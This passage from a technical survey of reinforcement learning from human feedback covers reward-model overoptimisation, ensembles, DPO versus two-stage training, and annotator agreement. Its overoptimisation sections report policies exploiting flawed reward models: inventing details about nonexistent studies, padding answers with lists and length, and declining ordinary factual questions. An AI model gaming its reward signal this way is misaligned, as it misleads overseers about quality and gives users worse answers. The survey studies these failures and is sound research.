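Random error in the fitted reward explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the fitted reward is the sum of a true reward with variance 1 and an independent error with variance 0.5, both normally distributed. A response whose fitted reward is 3 above average then has an expected true reward only 1/(1 + 0.5) × 3 = 2 above average. The policy gains less than the reward model predicts, but selecting responses with higher fitted rewards still raises the expected true reward.

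Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may still score longer answers higher when they are already far too long. Poor coverage can make the true reward rise and then fall even without neural networks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact example with a small set of possible outputs, where the fitted reward is too high for some rare, bad ones. As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

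### Which findings have held up

Later experiments have generally reproduced the widening gap between the fitted and the gold reward, but the fall in the gold reward depends on the set-up. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the gold reward's rise and fall with open models, as did *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

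In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families, and took the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. With a KL penalty of 0.005, the gold reward plateaued, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. But between 41% and 66% of the gain in fitted reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In the first run they examined, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

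The penalty probably explains the difference, since Gao and colleagues mostly used none. When they varied it, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. In Wang and colleagues' single run with a weaker penalty of 0.001, the fall was 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 for penalties of 0.01 and 0.05.

Behaviour can change a lot while the average stays flat. Wang and colleagues trained policies against two reward models, one starting from Qwen and the other from Llama. Both were fitted to comparisons from the same pool, and both had an accuracy of 79.8%. They asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% to 95% before this training. Those trained against the Llama-based one did so 17% to 30% of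 the time, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead.

The benefit of more comparisons has also held up. In best-of-64 selection, the share of the fitted gain without a matching gold gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192, closely followed

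a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants.

Their theory gives a reason for this shape. If the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, no method can gain more than

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a new prompt. The best of m draws from a bell curve grows only as √(log m), and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, or 37% for 500 times as much data. The formula also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of M.

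The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weak for the smallest reward model, where they explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation respectively, but stronger for the two larger models. A curve without a threshold fits from 600 comparisons upward, which suggests that the 2,000-comparison threshold was specific to the earlier set-up. Aouad and colleagues selected from fixed sets of responses and did not train a policy.

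Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy should also help. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total d among k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold reward, so each extra round would add less than the one before. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, most gains levelled off after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Fitting each reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked best. These results agree only roughly with the prediction, because Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay constant, while Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved.

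The findings on accuracy and policy size are less secure. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss hold up equally well under optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that read two stories and name the better one, instead of scoring each separately. They trained policies with fresh judgements from these models and rated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Larger judges generally led to higher-rated policies. With judges that answered directly, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak Elo rating of 1,488 when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

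Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but the policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. Among checkpoints of one reasoning judge, an earlier checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the lower ratings.

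In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, which lasted about 460 steps. Both results could be true, because a larger policy may cover the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

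### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Reward models fitted to the same comparisons can disagree about unusual responses, which is a sign that a high score may be an error. An ensemble combines several reward models to make use of this disagreement. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine five reward models: taking the mean reward, taking the lowest reward, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The rewards below are made up.

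| Response | Five fitted rewards | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 |

The mean favours B because one reward model overrates it. The other two methods favour A.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random, the improvement reached about 75%. With these noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but optimising its lowest reward or penalising variance did not.

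With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles of four and five reward models performed about equally well. *Scalable Ensembling* describes a version that uses less compute, with three scalar heads on one shared network. This version also reduced overoptimisation.

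An ensemble can also produce a worse policy than a single reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two rewards, given by reward models from different families. Separate judge models preferred this policy to the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained against a single reward model and 60.4% for one trained with a length penalty. An ensemble of two is a weak test of ensembling, but the result shows that taking the lower reward does not guarantee better responses.

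Researchers continue to propose alternatives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the fitted reward as uncertain and applies robust optimisation, an approach related to the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests another remedy and repeatedly measures how often the reward model and the gold model agree about the current policy's responses, which is more informative than accuracy on the original comparisons. Its experiments used KL penalties from 0.005 to 0.1, chosen in some set-ups by searching for the best value. This tuning matters because almost any remedy can look good against a baseline with a badly chosen penalty.

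### When ensemble members share an error

An ensemble removes only the errors that its members do not share. If k reward models have errors with variance v and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If each reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.22. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.39, and no number of models can bring it below 0.35. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is optimal for the average reward, which includes any bias the models share.

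In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for shared errors in reward models trained on human comparisons. They had no true gold model, so they evaluated policies with a larger reward model and with PaLM 2, a Google language model. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each version. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but two from different pretraining runs usually scored different responses highest among the same 16.

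Comparisons don't determine the constant added to all of a reward model's rewards for a prompt, so the researchers had to constrain it before combining the models. If two models differ only in that one adds 5 to every reward for a prompt, the other always gives the lowest reward. The researchers therefore added a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pulls the average reward of each pair towards zero.

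When a single reward model was used to select the best of n summaries, the larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble built from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble built from five pretraining runs. Coste and colleagues used the less varied kind of ensemble, in which all members started from the same pretrained model.

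Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some undesirable changes in the policy's outputs. The share of a chatbot's answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. In each case, all five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with the same change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble differ when the choice between responses is close, but can make the same error on responses far from the training data.

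### Overoptimisation in direct training

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. SLiC replaces the logistic loss with max(0, 1 − Δ), where Δ is the implicit reward gap. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

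With all three methods, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the PPO curve, so the data do not clearly favour either formula.

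Developers cannot easily detect this from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Controlling for length did not solve the problem either, although earlier work had found that DPO makes responses longer without making them better.

The underlying problem is that the loss does not determine how likely uncompared responses should be. Rafailov and colleagues showed this by training a small network, which chose one of three actions at each step, on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods made the compared sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

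In the summarisation experiments, the win rate at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and it got worse only after their probability had fallen further, so a lower probability for preferred responses is not always a bad sign.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also a fitted network. Gao and colleagues point out that their design measures only the gap between the fitted reward and the labels, not any gap between the labels and what people want. If the gold model also overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write them appears to improve.

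The simulated labels also differ from people's. Gao and colleagues used labels without errors, which contain no information about the size of the reward gaps, so they had to rescale the fitted rewards after training. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the better response wins 75% of the time whatever the reward gap. No Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce that pattern, because if A beats B and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, the model requires A to beat C at 9 to 1. Aouad and colleagues drew some of their labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square-root formula still fitted well, but this test assumes that the model's error rates are right. None of these gold models represents a group of judges with different tastes.

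Using related models can also affect the results. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other families' reward models did, though policies did not exploit same-family reward models more than others. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the gold judge came from the same family as all the other judges and answered directly, without reasoning, as did the judges that appeared better. A different judge from that family compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained with direct-answer judges in only 42, which is close to chance.

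The clearest evidence that the choice of gold model matters comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who measured overoptimisation with two evaluators. They found more of it with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the reward models' training data, than with a large reward model that had. A gold model that shares errors with the fitted reward models is therefore likely to make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

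## Experiments that compare the two routes on the same data

Gold-model experiments show how a policy can go wrong under either route. Researchers have to run both routes from the same starting model and on the same data to find out which makes better use of the comparisons.

### The early exchange

Rafailov and colleagues reported the first results, in which DPO did at least as well as PPO at writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. After developers scaled DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* described a heated debate over whether RLHF needed reinforcement learning.

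In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks once they used large batches, rescaled the reward signal within each batch and slowly updated the reference policy towards the trained one. They also found that DPO could favour responses unlike those in its data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO if it had a good reward model.

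Reward-model quality may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in the DPO paper was fairly weak, since it started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. But in the film-review experiment, DPO also did better than PPO trained on the true reward, so a weak reward model cannot fully explain the disagreement. Tuning probably mattered too, given how much Xu and colleagues' settings helped PPO.

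Another difference, which Lambert calls a core one, is that PPO trains on responses generated by the current policy, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Comparing the two methods changes the loss, the reward model and the training responses at once, so it can't show which change caused a difference in results.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues removed several of these differences by using the DPO loss for both routes. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They first trained models from the open Pythia family to imitate human-written summaries. Both routes then used the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

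In the direct route, which the paper calls offline DPO, the policy trained on these comparisons. The two-stage route first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, using the same starting model with one linear layer added. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for the DPO loss. This is a form of online DPO, but the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training, so they came from the current policy only at the start of training.

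The researchers used the same DPO settings for both routes and spent a lot of time tuning the offline version. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won, averaged over three random seeds.

| Policy | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
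| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of updates, online DPO from the starting model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes. A single win rate from 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. However, the two-stage route took more computation, because it also required training a reward model and generating up to 2.3 million summaries.

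Online training could also improve a policy already trained with offline DPO. For the smaller model, online training added 9.6 points without new human judgements, while a second pass through the original comparisons added only 2.5.

The gap might have come from an idiosyncrasy in GPT-4o's judgments. To check, the researchers calculated a training objective that combines the likelihood of the recorded choices with a KL penalty. The extra round of online DPO improved this objective too, so the same family of policies contained a better one by this measure than offline DPO had found. The equivalence theorem assumes exact optimisation, which real training does not achieve.

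University, industry and open-source groups had also found in 2024 that online methods performed better than offline ones. However, this controlled experiment used small policies and tested only summarisation.

### Five explanations that fall short

Fresh responses may simply be better training data. Tang and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion after testing several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object, with an argument rather than an experiment, that the reward model's labels add no information about people's preferences. Fresh responses could still help if this is true, because a policy with limited training can benefit from practice on the responses it is likely to write, even if a perfect learner could have worked out the same labels from the old data.

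Poor coverage is another possible explanation, because offline DPO does little to control the probability of responses outside its dataset. But in earlier experiments, DPO with an added KL penalty on the policy's own responses did not fully close the gap. The researchers add that both routes in their experiment used the same form of regularisation. This is weaker evidence against the coverage explanation, because the DPO loss directly constrains only the responses in its training pairs, and the two routes were trained on different pairs.

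Xu and colleagues suggested that offline training gets stuck in poor solutions more easily. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a gap between two runs that use the same loss, so the Pythia experiment tested a subtler version. Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find even if they are redundant, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. The researchers nearly tripled the online training set by adding posts from the imitation data. The win rate barely changed, rising from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

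Reward models might also benefit more than policies do from varied data. The human comparisons included summaries from many models, so to test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o chose the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, online DPO from the starting model reached 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline policy reached 65.2%.

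They count this as evidence against the explanation, because the extra round of online training still added 8.4 points, close to the 9.6 it added with human comparisons. But the advantage of online DPO from the starting model shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, and the explanation predicts a smaller gap.

Finally, reward models may generalise better than policies. To test this, the researchers fitted three kinds of reward to the same comparisons and measured the likelihood each gave to held-out choices, where random guessing would score 0.5.

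| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Policy's log-probability, without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

This measure depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as their order, so an implicit reward that ordered every pair correctly would still score close to 0.5 if its gaps were tiny. A second test used each reward to pick the best of up to 25 summaries from the same policy, which depends only on order. With enough summaries to choose from, the win rates gave the same ranking as the table.

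Separate reward models therefore generalised better in this task. The cause is still unclear, because the networks began from the same model and learned from the same comparisons.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. For example, solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed one only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

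In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others. A policy trained directly on comparisons has to learn the right direction at every point, so its data must cover all those choices.

Generating text involves a similar problem at every token. If the rule for judging text is simple, the comparisons may be enough to learn that rule but not enough to learn how to write well. The second stage then uses computation, instead of more human judgements, to find a policy whose text the reward model scores highly. Swamy and colleagues conclude that two-stage training needs less data for this reason.

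The reward model and the policy had almost the same architecture, so the explanation also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Other research supports this assumption, but the summarisation experiments did not test it directly.

One experiment tested whether a small network is enough to judge summaries. When the policy had 6.9 billion parameters, a much smaller reward model chose among its summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. Making the reward model larger than the policy did not help, but making the policy larger did. This fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, but choosing among 25 summaries is a mild test. In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, which optimised much harder against the reward model, larger reward models clearly did better.

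### Tasks where the gap should vanish

If the explanation is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when writing a good response is no harder than judging one. The researchers tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first task was to summarise a post in two words, which hardly requires the policy to plan ahead. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO won 21.9% of the comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. This gain of 1.3 points is much smaller than the 9.6-point gain for full summaries. However, there are also far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a dataset can cover them more easily, and the gain would also be smaller if poor coverage were the cause of the gap.

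In the other task, the true reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. The models had no access to the human-written summary. Judging summaries was about as hard as writing them, because a perfect reward model would have to encode the human-written summary for every post, and a policy that encoded the same text could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

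The advantage disappeared, as predicted. But it might have disappeared whatever caused the gap in the other experiments, because a reward model that isn't given the human-written summary may rank responses too poorly to improve any policy.

If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough data. An earlier version of the paper reports a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points after training on different fractions of the dataset. Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning to summarise well would take far more comparisons than the full dataset contains. That is possible, but the gap would also persist with more data if the policy family were too small.

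### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate, but they reject part of this account by showing that a policy can score responses accurately without being able to generate them.

Suppose correct answers must have an implicit reward 1 higher than incorrect ones, and β = 0.1. The policy then needs to make correct answers at most exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave them a total probability of one in a trillion, the new policy could still produce one only about once in 45 million attempts, even though its implicit reward would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

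One experiment compared the two kinds of reward on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit each point once. These trips are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Both rewards were trained from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to distinguish correct trips from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%. The policy used to compute the implicit reward produced no correct trips.

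The difficulty of writing responses therefore need not make an implicit reward inaccurate, though Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it could still make the trained policy worse. Their theorem shows only that an accurate implicit reward can exist, and ordinary training on human comparisons may not find it.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. To see why, suppose the hidden states stay fixed during training. After one step of size η on a comparison, a separate reward model changes its reward for a new response by

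η σ(−Δ) · h_new · (h_w − h_l),

where h_new is the hidden state of the new response. The reward rises if this hidden state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Hidden states reflect meaning, so what the model learns about one response can carry over to another with the same meaning but different words.

Now suppose a policy learns that "yes" is better than "no" as a one-word answer. If u_yes and u_no are the output layer's weights for these words, and h is the hidden state of the prompt, then

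log π(yes | x) − log π(no | x) = (u_yes − u_no) · h.

Training on this pair changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". The difference in implicit reward between "sure" and "nope" depends only on their own weights, so it stays the same. With fixed hidden states and one-token answers, training therefore doesn't change how an implicit reward ranks two words that never appeared in the training data.

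The effect can reverse in longer responses. The probabilities of all possible next words sum to one at each point in a sentence, so making "agree" more likely can make "concur" less likely. This can lower the reward for a response that means the same thing as the preferred one.

Razin's team showed this with four small language models, this time training all the layers. The models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so training had pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

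The results were more mixed on realistic data. The researchers trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback (general chat) or RewardMATH (solutions to maths problems). The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
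| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New comparisons from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Separate reward models did better on familiar topics with new wording, as the explanation predicts. But implicit rewards were about 10 points more accurate when models trained on chat judged maths and code, and the paper does not explain why. Judging a policy's new summaries of Reddit posts is closer to the first case, which may be why separate reward models did so well in the Pythia experiments.

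The researchers also tested two other possible causes of the difference, and neither explained it. They removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and they had the separate reward model read the hidden state at every token instead of only the last.

### Deliberately weakened models

Shi and colleagues compared the two routes when either the reward model or the policy is too limited. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, as the policy and took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward.

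Both routes used fresh responses for training. Online DPO used the true reward to calculate the exact preference probability for each pair. The two-stage route used a squared loss instead of PPO to fit the policy's implicit reward gap to the reward model's gap. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its scalar head.

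| Reward used in the two-stage route | Policy | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Full | Two-stage training, when the rewards were large |
| True reward | Weakened | Two-stage training |
| Weakened reward model | Full | Online DPO |
| Weakened reward model | Weakened | Online DPO |

These results match what the theory predicts for families that are too small. In the first row, the researchers multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4, and the advantage of two-stage training grew with the scale. This growth also fits their analysis, in which the online DPO loss approximates the true objective less well as the range of rewards grows.

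In the last two rows, online DPO received exact preference probabilities for every new pair, while the two-stage route relied on a weak reward model. A developer with a fixed dataset would not have those probabilities. The runs therefore show how much a poor reward model can hurt, but not that direct training on the same comparisons would do better.

In another experiment, researchers fitted reward models and DPO policies to the same limited data, between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons judged on either overall quality or safety. Separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of comparisons fell.

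That pattern supports the claim that reward models need less data, and it differs from the constant gap in the Pythia experiments. But it concerns the accuracy of the rewards, not the quality of the trained policies. Implicit rewards that depend on exact wording could produce the same pattern, because a small dataset contains fewer ways of saying the same thing. The researchers also did little tuning, and trained one of the reward models for six epochs instead of three.

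### Separating the reward model from fresh samples

The best-of-25 test in the Pythia experiments comes closest to isolating the effect of a separate reward model, because it used each reward to select from the same policy's summaries. Selecting with the separate reward model gave better summaries than selecting with DPO's implicit reward. When a DPO policy generated the summaries, selecting among them with DPO's implicit reward also raised the win rate. Fresh samples can therefore help without a separate reward model, and using one adds to the benefit.

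The dataset that GPT-4o labelled gives the best indication of how much the source of the training responses matters. Offline DPO and online DPO from the starting model both learned from summaries written by that model, and their win rates differed by only 2.0 points. With the original human comparisons, which included summaries from many models, the difference was 6.4 points. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the responses in the training pairs.

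This comparison is confounded because GPT-4o also replaced the human judges. It labelled the pairs and judged the final summaries, which probably helped every policy in that experiment. Online DPO also trained on the best and worst of 25 summaries, while offline DPO had only two to compare. Pairs with a larger difference in quality could help a policy learn even if the responses were not sampled from a more recent version of it.

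The further 8.4 points gained by training on the offline policy's own summaries are also hard to assign to one cause. Those new summaries need judging, which a reward model can do without more human work. But the extra round also added updates, and it used the offline DPO policy as the reference policy in place of the starting model. The KL constraint therefore allowed the final policy to move further from the starting model.

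Shi's experiments with weakened models gave both routes fresh samples, which avoids one of these problems. Any difference between the routes must then come from the loss or from the quality of the feedback. Fresh samples alone do not make the two routes equivalent, because two-stage training could still do better in the runs where both had access to the true reward.

A more direct test would relabel the original pairs with the reward model, so that only the source of the labels changes. Swamy and colleagues did not run this test because they saw no clear way to use a reward model in offline training. One way would be reward model distillation, which trains the policy so that the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in their reward model scores.

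## Studies of the people who make the comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges prefer one response in a pair to the other with a stable probability, and that a single set of scores determines the probabilities for all pairs. Researchers can test either assumption only with repeated judgements of the same pairs, which most training datasets lack.

### How often judges agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two judges of the same pair choose the same response. Two judges who choose at random agree half the time.

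*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that two labellers agreed 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, at 73% (±4 points). Their agreement ranged from about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy to about 80% when a person had written one of them. It reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, although its members had not taken the screening test that the first group had to pass. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time in a sample of about 320 comparisons for the company's early chat assistant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement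 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic had let the workers use their own ideas of what was helpful and had not selected them for agreement.

Later datasets keep several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a relevant graduate degree judged each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements where nobody had more than a slight preference.

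They also report a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This kappa measures disagreement as the average squared distance between two annotators' answers on the rating scale.

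*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 pairs, has a kappa of 0.89. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to strict recruitment and quality control, and to the removal of outlying labels. They kept the three labels that agreed most for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Such a filter would produce agreement even if the judges chose at random, because at least three of any five judges choosing between two responses must agree. The earlier HelpSteer2 data suggest how large this effect is. Kappa was 0.39 with every label included and 0.88 in a filtered version, although the two versions also asked annotators different questions.

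### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict a judge's choice. For one pair, let m be the share of judges who choose the more popular response. The best possible prediction is right with probability m, while two random judges agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Writing e = 2m − 1 turns these into (1 + e)/2 and (1 + e²)/2. If the average agreement over all pairs is a, the average of e² is therefore 2a − 1. Since e lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least 2a − 1 and at most the square root of that, so

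a ≤ highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. The ceiling is 72.6% if judges are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 83.6% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. It is unclear from the agreement rate alone whether the 72.4% could have been improved by 11 points or hardly at all.

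The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on how the test labels are made. If judges split 84 to 16 on every pair and the test label is the majority vote of three judges, a perfect reward model would match the label 93% of the time. In the summarisation study, replacing one label with the most common of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Small panels can make the ceiling look higher than it is. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, estimates one ceiling at 74.1%, the average share of five votes that went to the more popular design. Five judges tossing coins would average 69% by this formula, because one design always gets at least three votes.

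### Three causes that look the same

Suppose 70% of judgements favour response A over response B. The two responses may be close in quality, some judges may be careless, or the judges may want different things. Any of these can produce the same 70% split.

| Cause | Two different judges agree | One judge, asked twice, agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Close call: every judge picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
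| Carelessness: 40% of judges always pick A, the rest toss coins | 58% | 70% |
| Values: 70% of judges always pick A, 30% always pick B | 58% | 100% |

The fitted reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in every row. This is correct for a close call. It is too small when some judges are careless, because everyone who paid attention chose A, and when the judges' values differ, it doesn't describe anyone in the group.

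Asking the same people again helps separate the causes of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, judges agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time after three days, which shows that much disagreement occurs within one person. By the same formula, even a reward model that accounted for each judge's tastes could predict these choices with a maximum accuracy somewhere between 68% and 80%. This estimate is rough because the 68% comes from 75 comparisons and has a standard error of about 5 points.

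Careless judges also make mistakes on easy pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses such pairs to screen a chatbot's users, showing them responses from a stronger and a weaker model and keeping the labels of those who choose the stronger model's response more often. A user who honestly prefers the weaker model's style would look careless by this test.

### How much disagreement is systematic

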